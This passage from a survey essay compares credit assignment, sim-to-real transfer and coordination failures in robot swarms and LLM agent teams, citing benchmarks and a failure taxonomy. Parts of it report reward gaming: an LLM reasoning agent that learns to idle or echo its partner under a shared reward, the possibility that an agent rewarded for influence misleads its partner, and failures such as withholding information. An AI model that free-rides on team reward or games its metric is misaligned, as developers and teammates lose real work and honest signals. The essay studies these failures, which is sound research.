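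A foraging example shows the arithmetic. Robot A has already learned to deliver ten pucks a minute, and robot B is a beginner. Their reward is the total number of pucks:

| What B does | Pucks from A | Pucks from B | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tries, and gets in A's way | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Works competently, after practice | 8 | 8 | 16 |

B's first attempts lower the reward from 10 to 8, so B learns to stay parked. The pair never reaches a reward of 16, because B would first have to get worse results for a while.

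Economists would also have expected idle members, but for a different reason. In Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of teams, people work too little because each bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of what it produces. A robot in this example stays parked because trying to do the task makes the team's result worse, and it saves nothing by doing so.

Sunehag and colleagues saw the problem when one central learner controlled both agents. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports that it is also common when agents learn separately. Separate learners have a further difficulty because each is rewarded for things its teammate did out of its sight. B receives ten points a minute while parked, so it may learn that parking earns points.

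### Dividing the credit

A difference reward gives each agent the team's result minus what the team would have achieved without it:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ.

In the foraging example, G₋ᵢ for robot B is 10. B no longer gets credit for A's work, so its reward is 0 for staying parked, −2 for its clumsy first attempts and 6 once it is competent.

A difference reward makes learning much faster when A's output varies. Suppose A's output per minute has a standard deviation of three pucks, and B could add one puck per minute without getting in the way. Under the team reward, B would have to try each option for about 72 minutes to detect a one-puck difference at two standard errors. If a difference reward removed A's variation perfectly, one minute of each would be enough.

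But a difference reward subtracts the same 10 from each of B's options, so clumsy attempts still score two points less than parking. It corrects undeserved credit, but B still needs another incentive to keep practising. A difference reward is also hard to calculate. Sunehag and colleagues point out that it requires knowing the state of the whole system. Nobody can rerun the same minute in a real arena with one robot removed, so designers have to estimate the result, as Shtossel and Kaminka did for collisions.

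*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes that most other methods keep the team reward and divide the credit inside the learning algorithm. Sunehag and colleagues' value decomposition is one of these. It trains a network to predict the team's future reward as a sum:

Q(team) ≈ Q₁(what agent 1 has seen and does) + Q₂(what agent 2 has seen and does).

The network is trained without labels showing which agent earned each reward. But if agent 2 is about to deliver an object, only agent 2's observations predict the coming reward, so the network can reduce its error only by raising Q₂, agent 2's part of the sum. After training, each agent chooses the action with the highest value in its own part, without central control.

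Sunehag and colleagues tested this on seven versions of three grid games for two players, with ten training runs for each version. Value decomposition did much better than a central learner or two separate learners. In one game, Fetch, the team earned three points for each pick-up and five for each delivery. The network learned to assign most of these rewards to the right agent, although the game did not indicate which agent had scored.

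Even with this method, one agent became lazy in a single-corridor version of Fetch unless both agents used the same network weights. Sharing weights helps because an agent running the same network as a skilled teammate can't easily remain unskilled. But it makes the agents alike, which can be a problem in a corridor. In another game, where two agents had to pass each other, they did better when each also received a label for its role. Shared weights also caused problems in a game where one player's points were worth ten times the other's.

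A sum also can't represent an action whose value depends on what a teammate does. Suppose a box moves only if two robots push it. The team earns 10 points if both push and 0 if neither does, and loses 5 if only one does, because it wastes energy. Early in training, each robot pushes 20 percent of the time. The average results for a robot are then:

- pushing: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2
- resting: 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1

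Each robot has one value for pushing and one for resting, so both learn to rest. QMIX, a well-known successor, can combine the agents' values in more complicated ways, but raising one agent's value must never lower the team's. It therefore can't represent a case where pushing is best with a partner and worst without one.

### Two language models, one doing the thinking

Researchers now also train LLM agents together. According to *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026), an agent trained with a partner that never changes learns to act independently rather than adapt. But agents trained together usually share a reward, which can again leave some of them idle.

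In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in ReMA, an existing system in which two agents take turns on a mathematics problem. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and checks progress, and a "reasoning" agent does the calculations. The only reward is for a correct final answer, and every turn gets the same credit. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank reply or a summary of what the other agent had written, and the meta-thinking agent did most of the work.

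Zhang and colleagues measured idleness by blocking the model's attention to everything an agent had written in one turn and recording how much this changed the model's predictions for the next turn. A small change meant the turn had contributed little. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero.

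The effect on accuracy was less clear. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the team scored 75.0 percent before training and 74.4 percent after, a difference of three problems. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised the score to 75.6 percent and narrowed the gap in influence without closing it. Differences this small could be due to chance. The average over seven benchmarks is stronger evidence. A single agent trained on the same base model scored 55.1 percent, while the ReMA team scored 52.0 percent.

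The two agents had the same weights and differed only in their prompts. Shared weights had prevented laziness in Fetch but did not here, probably because the prompts differed. One network can learn to work under one prompt and idle under another.

### Why the reasoning agent stopped contributing

Zhang and colleagues blame a detail of the training method, which divides the credit for each attempt by its number of turns so that long conversations don't dominate. If one attempt succeeds in two turns and another in four, each turn gets half the credit in the short attempt and a quarter in the long one, so training reinforces each turn in the short attempt twice as strongly. Early in training, attempts with blank replies or summaries tended to be shorter, so successful ones got this advantage.

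This explanation is only partly convincing. Zhang and colleagues say that the bias favours short attempts over long ones even when both fail, but their formula implies the opposite, because a failed short attempt also gets twice the weight per turn and so training discourages it more strongly. The net effect depends on how often short and long attempts succeed.

The cause also differs from that of the idle footballer, whose shots made the team's result worse. Here, a reply could be as useful as before and still be disfavored because it lengthened the conversation. In both cases, members get the same reward whether or not they did the work.

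To fix this, Zhang and colleagues stopped dividing by the number of turns, added a reward for turns that influenced the next one, and trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when it had gone wrong. With these changes, both agents' influence grew during training. On its own, this is weak evidence that the remedy worked, because the training rewarded something very close to what the researchers were measuring, and an agent can also influence its partner by misleading it.

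The accuracy results are better evidence. The average score across the seven benchmarks rose to 58.4 percent, higher than the averages for both ReMA and the single agent. With a larger model, the team with the remedy averaged 62.5 percent and the single agent 58.1 percent, although the single agent remained slightly ahead on two benchmarks. Leaving out any part of the remedy lowered the scores. On a set of Olympiad problems, the smaller model's score fell from 52.3 to 45.3 percent without the reward for influence, and to 47.9 percent with the division by turns left in place.

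### Difference rewards for language models

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied a difference reward more directly. In their teams, a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Solver also answers the problem alone, and the Thinker's credit starts from the difference between the two results. If the Solver is right both times, the Thinker earns nothing. The method can't treat the Solver the same way, because without a Solver there is no answer to score.

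The gains were uneven. With one training algorithm, this credit beat a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons and lost the other five. It won on MATH500 with all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On a test with only 40 questions, its results ranged from 15 points better to 12.5 points worse. With another algorithm, it won four of ten comparisons, tied three and lost three. It also used extra computation, which the comparison didn't control for. Li and colleagues didn't track the Thinker's influence as Zhang and colleagues did, so higher accuracy doesn't establish that the method stopped agents from idling.

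Removing an agent is also a crude way to test what it wrote. Without a Thinker, the Solver reads a different prompt, so the comparison measures the value of having a Thinker rather than the value of a particular message. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace one message instead. They return the team to the moment before the message, insert an alternative, and let the other agents continue to the end. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the alternatives.

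Designers can only estimate this comparison for robots, but they can run it directly for a team that works entirely in text. Chen and colleagues tested the method in a two-agent team by ranking alternative messages and comparing the result with a reference ranking based on 16 continuations per message. Rankings based on four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two reference rankings. A network trained to predict the value of messages, the usual substitute in robot learning, reached only 0.29. Training with the method also raised accuracy on MATH500 by 8.3 percentage points over the stronger of two existing approaches. This is the best evidence that a credit-assignment remedy from robot learning works for LLM teams, although Chen and colleagues measured only the quality of the credit and the final accuracy, not idleness.

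The method needs more runs as teams grow. It needs at least two alternatives at every decision, so eight runs per problem are too few for a team that makes five decisions. It also depends on a complete record of everything that affects the outcome. A team that has emailed a customer or changed a live database can't go back and try something else, so its designers have to estimate credit as they would for robots.

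## Evolved swarms that work in simulation and fail on real robots

Researchers usually evolve controllers in simulation because evolution needs so many trial runs. Hasselmann and colleagues allowed 200,000 runs for each design, which at three minutes each would take nearly 14 months of continuous operation on real robots. But controllers often perform worse on real robots than in simulation, and this reality gap is wider for some controllers than for others. A controller that outperforms another in simulation can therefore do worse than it on real robots, which Ligot and Birattari call a rank inversion. This is a serious problem for evolutionary methods because they keep whatever scores best in the simulator.

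### Evolved networks and ready-made behaviours

Mauro Birattari's group at the Université libre de Bruxelles found a clear case. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared EvoStick, the plain evolutionary method described earlier, with a new method called Vanilla. Vanilla assembles each controller from twelve hand-written modules instead of evolving a neural network. Six modules are behaviours, such as exploring, stopping or moving towards neighbours, and six are conditions for switching between behaviours, such as a black floor or a random chance. A controller can have at most four states, each with at most four outgoing transitions.

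In a simple controller of this kind, the robot moves towards its neighbours until the floor beneath it is black, then stops. Ten times a second, it has a 25 percent chance of setting off again. Vanilla tries many such combinations in simulation and drops those that do significantly worse than others.

EvoStick and Vanilla both produced controllers for 20 e-pucks on two missions, gathering on one of two black patches and foraging. EvoStick's controllers did better than Vanilla's in simulation but worse on the robots.

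The two methods also search in different ways, so as a control, Francesca and colleagues used Vanilla's search procedure to tune EvoStick's type of network. The resulting networks did no better than EvoStick's in simulation or on robots, so a stronger search doesn't explain Vanilla's advantage.

*AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison on five new missions. Five doctoral students devised the missions without knowing which methods would be compared, and wrote controllers for each other's missions, once with complete freedom and once using only Vanilla's modules. On real robots, the controllers the students built from the modules did best overall, which none of the students had expected. Vanilla came second, significantly ahead of both EvoStick and the students' unrestricted controllers. In one mission, the robots had to cover a white square and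 line the edge of a black circle. In four of EvoStick's ten runs, at least one of the two had no robots.

The students had four hours per controller and could test only in simulation. These limits made the comparison fair to the automatic methods, but the results probably understate what human designers can do when they can watch real robots and fix problems. A later version of Vanilla, called Chocolate, used the same modules with a better search and outperformed even the restricted students.

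Hasselmann and colleagues then tested whether more advanced evolutionary methods would close the gap. They compared nine methods, including EvoStick, on five missions with 20 e-pucks. Some evolved the network's wiring as well as its weights, and two used an extra layer, which gave them about 350 weights instead of 50. In simulation, all nine significantly outperformed a random walk, and they generally did about as well as Chocolate. On real robots, they did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The differences between the nine also disappeared, so the more advanced methods had no practical advantage.

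Ligot and Birattari measured how much scores dropped in foraging and gathering missions. On average, EvoStick's controllers lost 81 percent of their simulated score on real robots, while Chocolate's lost 29 percent. If those averages applied to a single mission, EvoStick would need 3.7 times Chocolate's score in simulation to match it on real robots.

### How a search can overfit a simulator

Hasselmann and colleagues saw two main differences between the simulated and real swarms. Simulated robots slid off each other and the walls, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. The simulated robots were also identical, whereas real ones differ slightly in their sensors and motors, so groups that circled smoothly in simulation moved irregularly in the arena. Both problems were worse where robots crowded together, and testing one robot alone would have missed much of the trouble.

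However, all the methods used the same simulator and the same type of robot. The random walk did about as well in the arena as in simulation, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate. Hasselmann and colleagues therefore blame overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers. A search through thousands of networks will find some that score well partly because of details found only in the simulator. A flexible network can exploit more of these details than a four-state controller can, and the random walk can't overfit because no search tuned it.

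The robot experiments don't fully separate this explanation from a simpler one, which is that Chocolate may owe part of its advantage to having good modules rather than few. Experts wrote the modules by hand, and every behaviour except stopping includes obstacle avoidance. This may have kept the robots from getting stuck, regardless of how many other controllers the method could have produced.

### A second simulator in place of reality

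A common explanation of the reality gap is that the real world is more complicated than any simulator. In *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, Ligot and Birattari (2018) asked whether the gap can occur without this extra complexity. They designed controllers in one simulator and tested them in another, which they call a pseudo-reality.

The two simulators ran the same software and differed only in their noise settings. In the second, wheel noise was three times as strong and light-sensor noise 18 times as strong, and a robot failed to locate a given neighbour 90 percent of the time instead of 85 percent. These changes were enough to reproduce both the performance drop and the rank inversion.

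The light sensors are a possible cause. The gathering mission has no light source, so in the first simulator these sensors read close to zero. Their weights hardly affect the score, so evolution can leave them at almost any value. In the second simulator, the sensors produce large random readings, which the network feeds into the wheel speeds. A modular controller ignores the light sensors unless it includes a behaviour that uses them.

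The experiment shows that a rank inversion can occur without the physics that the simulator lacks, such as realistic friction. It also weakens the objection about obstacle avoidance, since robots got stuck equally easily in both simulators. Friction may still have contributed to the failures on real robots.

Ligot and Birattari had adjusted the second simulator by trial and error until it produced the inversion, so this experiment shows only that such an inversion is possible. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* (2020), they drew many pseudo-realities at random from a range around the original settings, parts of which had less noise than the original. The drop still occurred, which makes it less likely that one unusual choice of settings had caused it. However, they had tuned the range to imitate the same robot results, so it wasn't an independent choice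 either.

Their 2022 analysis of 1,021 controllers is a better test because it covers many methods and missions that were not used in the tuning. Evolved networks typically scored about six times as high in the original simulator as on real robots, while the typical error for controllers built from modules was only about a third. The second simulator's estimates for the evolved networks were much better but still poor.

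Ligot and Birattari also checked whether simulation could predict which of two controllers would do better on robots. Across 43,520 pairs, the original simulator was right for 47 percent and the second for 54 percent. When the controllers came from different types of method, such as a network and a set of modules, the original was right for 51 percent and the second for 67 percent. When both came from the same type, both simulators were right less than half the time. A second simulator can therefore help identify a fragile type of controller, but is little use for choosing between two evolved networks.

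### What helps, and what it costs

If the second simulator were simply more realistic, controllers designed in it should do better on real robots. Ligot and Birattari tested this with 80 controllers, each of which ran once on 20 e-pucks:

| Method | Simulator used for design | Average drop on robots | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoStick | Original | 81% | 74–88% |
| EvoStick | Second, with more noise | 86% | 80–92% |
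| Chocolate | Original | 29% | 20–38% |
| Chocolate | Second, with more noise | 25% | 13–37% |

More noise made no clear difference to either method. Adding noise is a standard remedy for the reality gap, and all the methods that Hasselmann and colleagues compared already used it, along with random starting positions. The result covers only one alternative noise setting, so varying the conditions more widely during evolution might still help.

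A more accurate simulator could also reduce the gap, but Kuckling doubts that this will solve the problem for swarms. No simulation matches the real system exactly, and simulating thousands of robots in detail would take too much computing power. Engineers can avoid the transfer from simulation by evolving controllers on the robots themselves. But the robots then have to run for a long time, they may damage themselves while their controllers are still bad, and each has to estimate the swarm's performance from what it can sense locally.

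Of these remedies, using fewer, coarser building blocks has the best support, but it limits what the swarm can do. A neural network can in principle connect any sensor reading to any movement, while Chocolate can only combine the behaviours that its designers provided. *AutoMoDe-Mate* introduced a specialised method for three missions that depended on how the robots spread out in space. The method performed significantly better than Chocolate both in simulation and with 20 e-pucks taken together. Kuckling points out that automatic design turns back into manual design if designers have to build a new method whenever the modules don't suit a mission.

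A design method can perform poorly even when its modules are good enough for the mission. In the 2015 comparison, EvoStick beat Vanilla at forming a connected network over the largest possible area. But the students and Chocolate both did well on that mission using Vanilla's modules, so a good combination existed and Vanilla failed to find it.

Evolved networks can also work well on real robots, as they did for Alkilabi and colleagues' box-pushing e-pucks. But those robots had a camera chosen for the task, whereas EvoStick had to handle every mission without a designer adjusting it.

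Recent evidence of successful transfer is encouraging but limited. The better reward in Gal Kaminka and Yinon Douchan's 2025 foraging experiments also helped on real robots, but learning how to respond to an imminent collision is a much narrower task than learning a whole controller. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) uses information from real robots to improve the simulation, then moves the resulting behaviours back onto robots ("Real2Sim2Real").

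### Whether tuned LLM teams keep their advantage

Developers can also tune the design of an LLM team, including its roles, prompts and rules for who messages whom. A design that scores best on one benchmark might lose its advantage on other tasks, with another model or with unfamiliar partners. There is little direct evidence on this, and no close counterpart to the robot experiments.

The closest parallel among LLM agents is in Kim and colleagues' comparison, where teams that beat a single agent at financial analysis did worse than a single agent at fixing software bugs. A developer who relied on the finance results to choose a team for software would have chosen badly. But these are different jobs, whereas EvoStick and Vanilla swapped ranks on the same missions. The comparison also didn't first tune a team to one of the jobs, so the reversal isn't evidence of overfitting.

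The evidence on new models and partners is even weaker. The newer models in the dining-table task also had a different prompt and different rules. The results with fixed contributions in the game about avoiding a shared loss give developers a reason to test a team with unfamiliar partners, but they don't show whether tuning makes the team more fragile.

A direct test would be to tune several team designs on one benchmark, some lightly and some heavily, then run them unchanged on similar tasks with a different model. If overfitting is the cause, the heavily tuned designs should lose the most, and limiting the search to a few standard structures should reduce the loss. If every design lost about the same share of its score, the new setting might just be harder. This test would be easier to run than the robot version because changing the model requires no new hardware.

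Without such a test, we don't know whether tuned LLM teams fail for the same reason as evolved swarms or whether the same remedy would help them. The concern could have been raised without the robot experiments, because Francesca and colleagues took their explanation from machine learning. Stuart Geman and colleagues had described the trade-off for neural networks in 1992. A more flexible model can fit more patterns, but what it learns depends more on the particular examples it was trained on.

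## LLM agents given the tasks of robot swarms

Most of the LLM teams described so far had jobs that no robot swarm does, such as fixing software. Other researchers have given language models robot swarm tasks: flocking, foraging, surrounding a target or pushing a heavy block. These groups have often done badly, but that alone doesn't support the analogy with robots. A flock can break up because its members disrupt each other or because each is bad at geometry. If poor geometry is the cause, a single agent will fail too, and a better model should solve the problem.

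### Flocks that gather at one point

*Challenges Faced by Large Language Models in Solving Multi-Agent Flocking* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2024) tested five simulated agents, each controlled by its own copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Every round, each agent read the others' coordinates and chose where to move. The agents had to form a circle, lattice or V and keep a set distance from their nearest neighbour. In nearly 60 percent of the circle tests, they gathered at a single point instead.

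One agent's explanations suggest why. It took "form a circle" to mean that it should be equally far from all the others, which would put it at the centre of the circle rather than on the rim. If all five agents make this mistake, they all move towards the centre.

To find the cause, Li, Menon and colleagues simplified the task step by step. Three agents that only had to keep five units apart still gathered. Two agents that had to stay ten units apart sometimes met and sometimes drifted away from each other. Finally, one agent moved while the other stood still, and the moving agent still didn't keep its distance, so group behavior can't explain the failure. In one test the moving agent was at x = −16.96 and the other at x = 17.04, but the model placed the other agent to the left of the moving one, probably because it overlooked the minus sign.

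Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models*, found similar weaknesses in GPT-4o and reduced them by changing the prompt. Their simulated ants had to carry food back to a nest by following the nest's scent. The prompt first gave the scent's strength as numbers, such as 196.84 to the left, 196.39 ahead and 195.76 to the right, and the ants sometimes walked away from the stronger scent. They did much better when the prompt instead named the direction of the strongest scent. An e-puck's controller doesn't have this difficulty because the robot's sensors already indicate roughly where a neighbour is.

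The same researchers' simulated birds often chose headings opposite to those of an ordinary flocking program. The prompt had to explain that the simulator measured angles clockwise from north, as a compass does. An angle of 135 degrees points south-east on a compass but north-west in school geometry, which measures anticlockwise from east.

Rahman and colleagues' LLM version of Boids took about 300 times as long as the ordinary program and didn't match its behaviour either. Over 30 trials, the LLM birds stayed together less well, kept their distance less reliably and varied more from trial to trial. Each trial lasted only five steps, so the experiment mainly tested whether the model could calculate each correction to a bird's movement. The prompts also didn't specify the size of some corrections, using phrases such as "move slightly".

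In their ant colony simulation, the ants had to settle on the shorter of two paths, guided by pheromone, the chemical trail that ants leave. In the last phase of an 18-step run, the LLM version chose the shorter path every time, compared with 73 percent of the time for the ordinary algorithm. But the LLM's prompt specified when to explore and when to favour the better path. With an earlier prompt that lacked this schedule, the LLM didn't explore at all. The ordinary algorithm reached about 98 percent by step 200 of a longer run. It ran 30 trials of 500 steps in ten seconds, while the LLM version needed 27 minutes for 30 trials of 18 steps.

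Tests of single models suggest the same conclusion. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) reports that accuracy on spatial questions fell as the grid grew. In *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, Jiwatode and Fuchs (2026) improved models' success in games by turning on their thinking mode and letting them plan several moves ahead. In *SocialGrid* (2026), seven agents had to find their way to assigned tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model without a planning assistant, completed half of its tasks unaided and all of them with the assistant.

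More training doesn't always help. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes agents that had to turn towards dirt and fire a cleaning beam at it. They fired in 95.8 percent of 5,250 decisions and never turned. After reinforcement learning on a single agent, the share of decisions to fire rose to 98.4 percent.

### Leaving the driving to ordinary code

Li and colleagues avoided the problem of steering in *LLM-Foraging*. They started from a classical foraging controller inspired by ants and gave a language model, GPT-5-mini, only three decisions:

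| Situation | Options for the model | What the classical controller does |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has just delivered an item | Return to where it found the item, follow a shared trail or search somewhere new | Chooses by chance, with odds that depend on how much food it saw there |
| The robot has come back empty-handed | The same three | Follows a trail if there is one, otherwise searches somewhere new |
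| The robot has searched for 60 seconds without success | Keep searching or go home | Goes home with a fixed probability at each waypoint |

The classical controller still drove the robot, avoided collisions, picked up items and laid trails. Each simulated robot had its own model, and the models exchanged no messages, so the robots coordinated only through the shared trails.

The baseline was the classical controller. A genetic algorithm had tuned its seven settings for six robots in an arena eight metres square, with 128 items in clusters of uneven size. Li and colleagues compared it with the LLM version in 36 combinations of team size, arena size and layout. The LLM version collected more items in 33 of them, and its average gain was 70 percent. The gain was 142 percent when the items lay in four equal clusters, 49 percent when the clusters were uneven and 19 percent when the items were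 scattered at random. All three losses were in the largest arena with scattered items, and none exceeded 7 percent.

The classical baseline's settings were tuned for only one of the 36 combinations, which put it at a disadvantage in the other 35. This can't explain the whole gap, since the LLM version also won in the combination the baseline was tuned for. Even there, however, the tuning used 12-minute trials, while the tests lasted 20 minutes. The LLM version could also send an empty-handed robot back to an earlier find, which the baseline's controller didn't allow.

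It is also unclear whether these decisions need a language model. In the paper's worked example, the model sends a robot back to a spot with plenty of food because no trails exist yet. A one-line rule could do the same, but the comparison didn't include one.

Each call to the model took 6.6 seconds on average. A robot at full speed covers two metres in that time, so the model couldn't have steered it around a neighbour. Robots called the model only about once a minute, which made the delay tolerable. Total collections rose with every increase in team size up to ten robots, so these tests never reached the point where crowding makes a foraging swarm collect less.

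### Thirteen models on five swarm tasks

In *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025) let the models make every decision. Their benchmark, SwarmBench, is unrelated to the *SwarmBench* that measures how well an orchestrator uses subagents. The figures below come from the version of the paper that compares 13 models, with five runs per model and task.

The agents move on a grid. Each sees only the five-by-five square around it, and is also given its own coordinates and its observations from the last five rounds. It can send a message of up to 120 characters to the agents in view, which receive it in the next round without the sender's name. All agents choose their moves simultaneously, based on the state of the grid at the start of the round.

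| Task | How the group scores | Best average | Median model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | Surround a faster prey | 9.6 (o4-mini) | 3.4 |
| Synchronization | Get all lights on, then all off, and so on | 12.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 1.8 |
| Foraging | Deliver food to a nest | 5.8 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 1.4 |
| Flocking | Move closer to a given shape | 9.4 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 6.1 |
| Transport | Push a block out of an exit, then leave | 0.71 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0 |

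Most models scored highest in flocking, partly because its score rewards partial progress. No model was best at every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in synchronization by a wide margin but averaged only 1.2 in foraging.

Transport resembles the box-pushing task that Kube and Zhang gave their robots. An agent pushes with a force of 2 but has a weight of 1, and the block has a weight of 5. A group of k agents can therefore move it only if

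2k ≥ k + 5,

so it takes at least five agents pushing the same way. Only DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini scored at all. For both, the standard deviation is exactly twice the average, which is possible over five runs only if four of them scored zero. So only two of the 65 transport runs earned any points.

A log from this task shows how a mistake about geometry can spread. The block lay in row 3, with a line of agents directly below it in row 4. The only messages one agent received were proposals to push the block left. Under the prompt's rules, an agent can push a block left only from the block's right side, so the agents below it couldn't do this. The agent joined the plan anyway and decided to move up into a cell it had just listed as occupied. It had chosen the same move in each of the four previous rounds. A lone agent could also get the direction wrong, but no other agents would confirm its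 mistake.

Ruan and colleagues found that in several tasks, messages predicted an agent's next action better than what the agent could see did. Message content generally predicted the final score less well than physical behaviour did, such as how far the agents moved. In Pursuit, however, the share of digits in the messages correlated most strongly with the score, which may reflect agents sharing coordinates.

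The logs contain some failures that could happen to a single agent and others that require a group. Among the first kind, Claude 3.5 Haiku agents kept drifting in one direction wherever the prey was, and Gemini 2.0 Flash agents lost track of the nest once it dropped out of their five-round memory. Among the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents crowded into small areas and blocked each other's way to the food, and some Gemini agents formed a cluster that shared little with the rest of the group. The paper gives examples of these failures but doesn't count them, and it has no single-agent test for comparison.

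Changing the group's size gives some indirect evidence. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, foraging got worse as the group grew from 8 to 16 agents, and Ruan and colleagues suspect congestion. But a decline with group size can also come from a single model's weakness. In *Controlling Collectives of AI Agents in Reasoning Space with Spatial Transformers* (2026), one central language model steered a flock of robots. As the flock grew, the model gave some robots incoherent commands or produced the wrong number of commands, and the flock broke up.

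### Failures that remain without the geometry

Synchronization is the best of the five tasks for separating the two explanations, because switching a light on or off requires no geometry. A single agent would always be unanimous, so it could score by switching its light every round. A group could do almost as well, because every agent's prompt includes the round number. If all agents kept their lights on in even rounds and off in odd ones, they would score nearly 100 points in 100 rounds, but the median model averaged 1.8.

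The agents had no such convention, and agents that all copy their neighbours at once can end up in the same livelock as the robots in the corridor. This livelock is a likely cause of the low scores, but the published results don't show how often it happened.

Stronger evidence comes from Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Waggle*, who ran three of these tasks with 16, 32 and 64 agents. Ordinary software suggested an action to each agent based on what that agent knew, and several methods of coordination started from the same suggestions. This largely removes differences in individual skill. The scores for 64 agents were:

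| Coordination | Pursuit | Foraging | Synchronization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 7.00 | 2.86 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary messages | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Hand-written rule with signals that expire | 6.19 | 2.33 | 1.50 |
| Waggle | 8.23 | 4.33 | 4.20 |

Agents did much worse at pursuit and foraging with ordinary messages than with none, and the loss grew with group size. Messages lowered the pursuit score by 12 percent with 16 agents, 38 percent with 32 and 86 percent with 64. These are averages over only five random seeds, but foraging shows the same trend. This is a collective failure because a single agent receives no messages.

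Waggle did best in all three tasks with 64 agents. Every agent runs the same language model, trained for coordination, on its own local information. The agents' signals expire after a while, and an agent can drop a commitment when new evidence contradicts it. When Zou and colleagues removed the ability to drop commitments, groups could hardly recover from outdated plans, while removing expiry only slowed their recovery. Stale information therefore did the most harm when agents couldn't act on newer information.

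The same work includes a test with no spatial element, in which each agent holds part of the data needed to solve a problem and can talk only to a few neighbours. As the group grew from 16 agents to 64, success fell from 75 to 14 percent with ordinary messages and from 86 to 58 percent with Waggle. Information has further to travel in a larger group, but Waggle still did better when agents were allowed more rounds of communication.

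Other groups fail to settle on a common plan even when their members reason well. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents working on mathematics problems often changed their answers after reading each other's reasoning, so a majority in one round could disappear in the next. In *CRAFT* (2026), three agents with different views of a structure direct a builder. The three may each tell the builder to remove a different block, and these conflicting instructions can stall the work.

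Formation flying has the same difficulty. Five robots can each plan a perfect circle and still fail to form one if their circles have different centres. *LLM-Flock* (Li and Zhou, 2025) therefore had robots adopt the plans of better-connected neighbours until they agreed. It reports that this produced more stable formations than earlier LLM methods did, in tests with five models including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. Li and Zhou also flew the system on small drones. They used an ordinary program to check for collisions rather than relying on the models' geometry alone.

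Sharing information can help a flock if the language model doesn't have to process it. In *Controlling Collectives of AI Agents in Reasoning Space with Spatial Transformers*, models that had to reason about their neighbours' states did worse than models without any communication, because little of their reasoning was about where to go. When a separate network combined the robots' outputs, the error in the flock's heading fell from 2.79 degrees with 8 robots to 0.34 with 1,024. Averaging independent errors would have reduced it to about 0.25 degrees, so the larger flock got most of the improvement expected from averaging.

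### Which explanation the evidence supports

The early flocking failures happened because the models reasoned poorly about geometry, so they are weak evidence about swarms. The same weakness probably lowered many of the SwarmBench scores. All 13 models tested on SwarmBench are now out of date, and stronger ones may do much better at pursuit or transport. The later tests with Waggle don't settle whether they would, because those tests used a specially trained model rather than the newest general ones.

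A better model may not be enough to fix the group failures. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports that LLM teams scored about 6 percent at all three levels of difficulty, and that larger open-weight models weren't consistently better than smaller ones. Some of its tasks also required navigation, so these scores reflect both navigation and coordination.

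The group failures support the analogy with robots most clearly when the agents are indistinguishable. Zou and colleagues prove a version of the corridor argument for nameless agents that have to choose a leader. Giving the agents temporary priorities helped mainly on symmetrical networks, just as an order of precedence helps in a corridor.

The parallel between robot swarms and LLM agents is weaker for the harm done by messages. The robots in the corridor and the foragers in Lerman and Galstyan's model sent no messages, so this harm couldn't have been predicted from their failures. The Universal Scalability Law comes closer to predicting it, because it includes the work of keeping members consistent.

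## What goes wrong in working teams of LLM agents

In most of the LLM experiments described so far, researchers started with a failure they already suspected, such as deadlock, and set up a situation that could provoke it. Another approach is to collect records of LLM teams at work, sort the failures, and only then look for a robot precedent.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in seven frameworks, which are software packages for building LLM teams. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company whose agents have roles such as chief executive and programmer. Another, AG2, has agents solve mathematics problems by talking to each other. Human experts read about 150 traces, or records of runs, and defined the kinds of failure they saw. These definitions make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy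 (MAST). A language model then applied them to a larger collection, which had grown to 1,642 traces by the latest version.

A trace can have several labels, and the percentages below are shares of all labels:

| Category | Failure type | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a finished step | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
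| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
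| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

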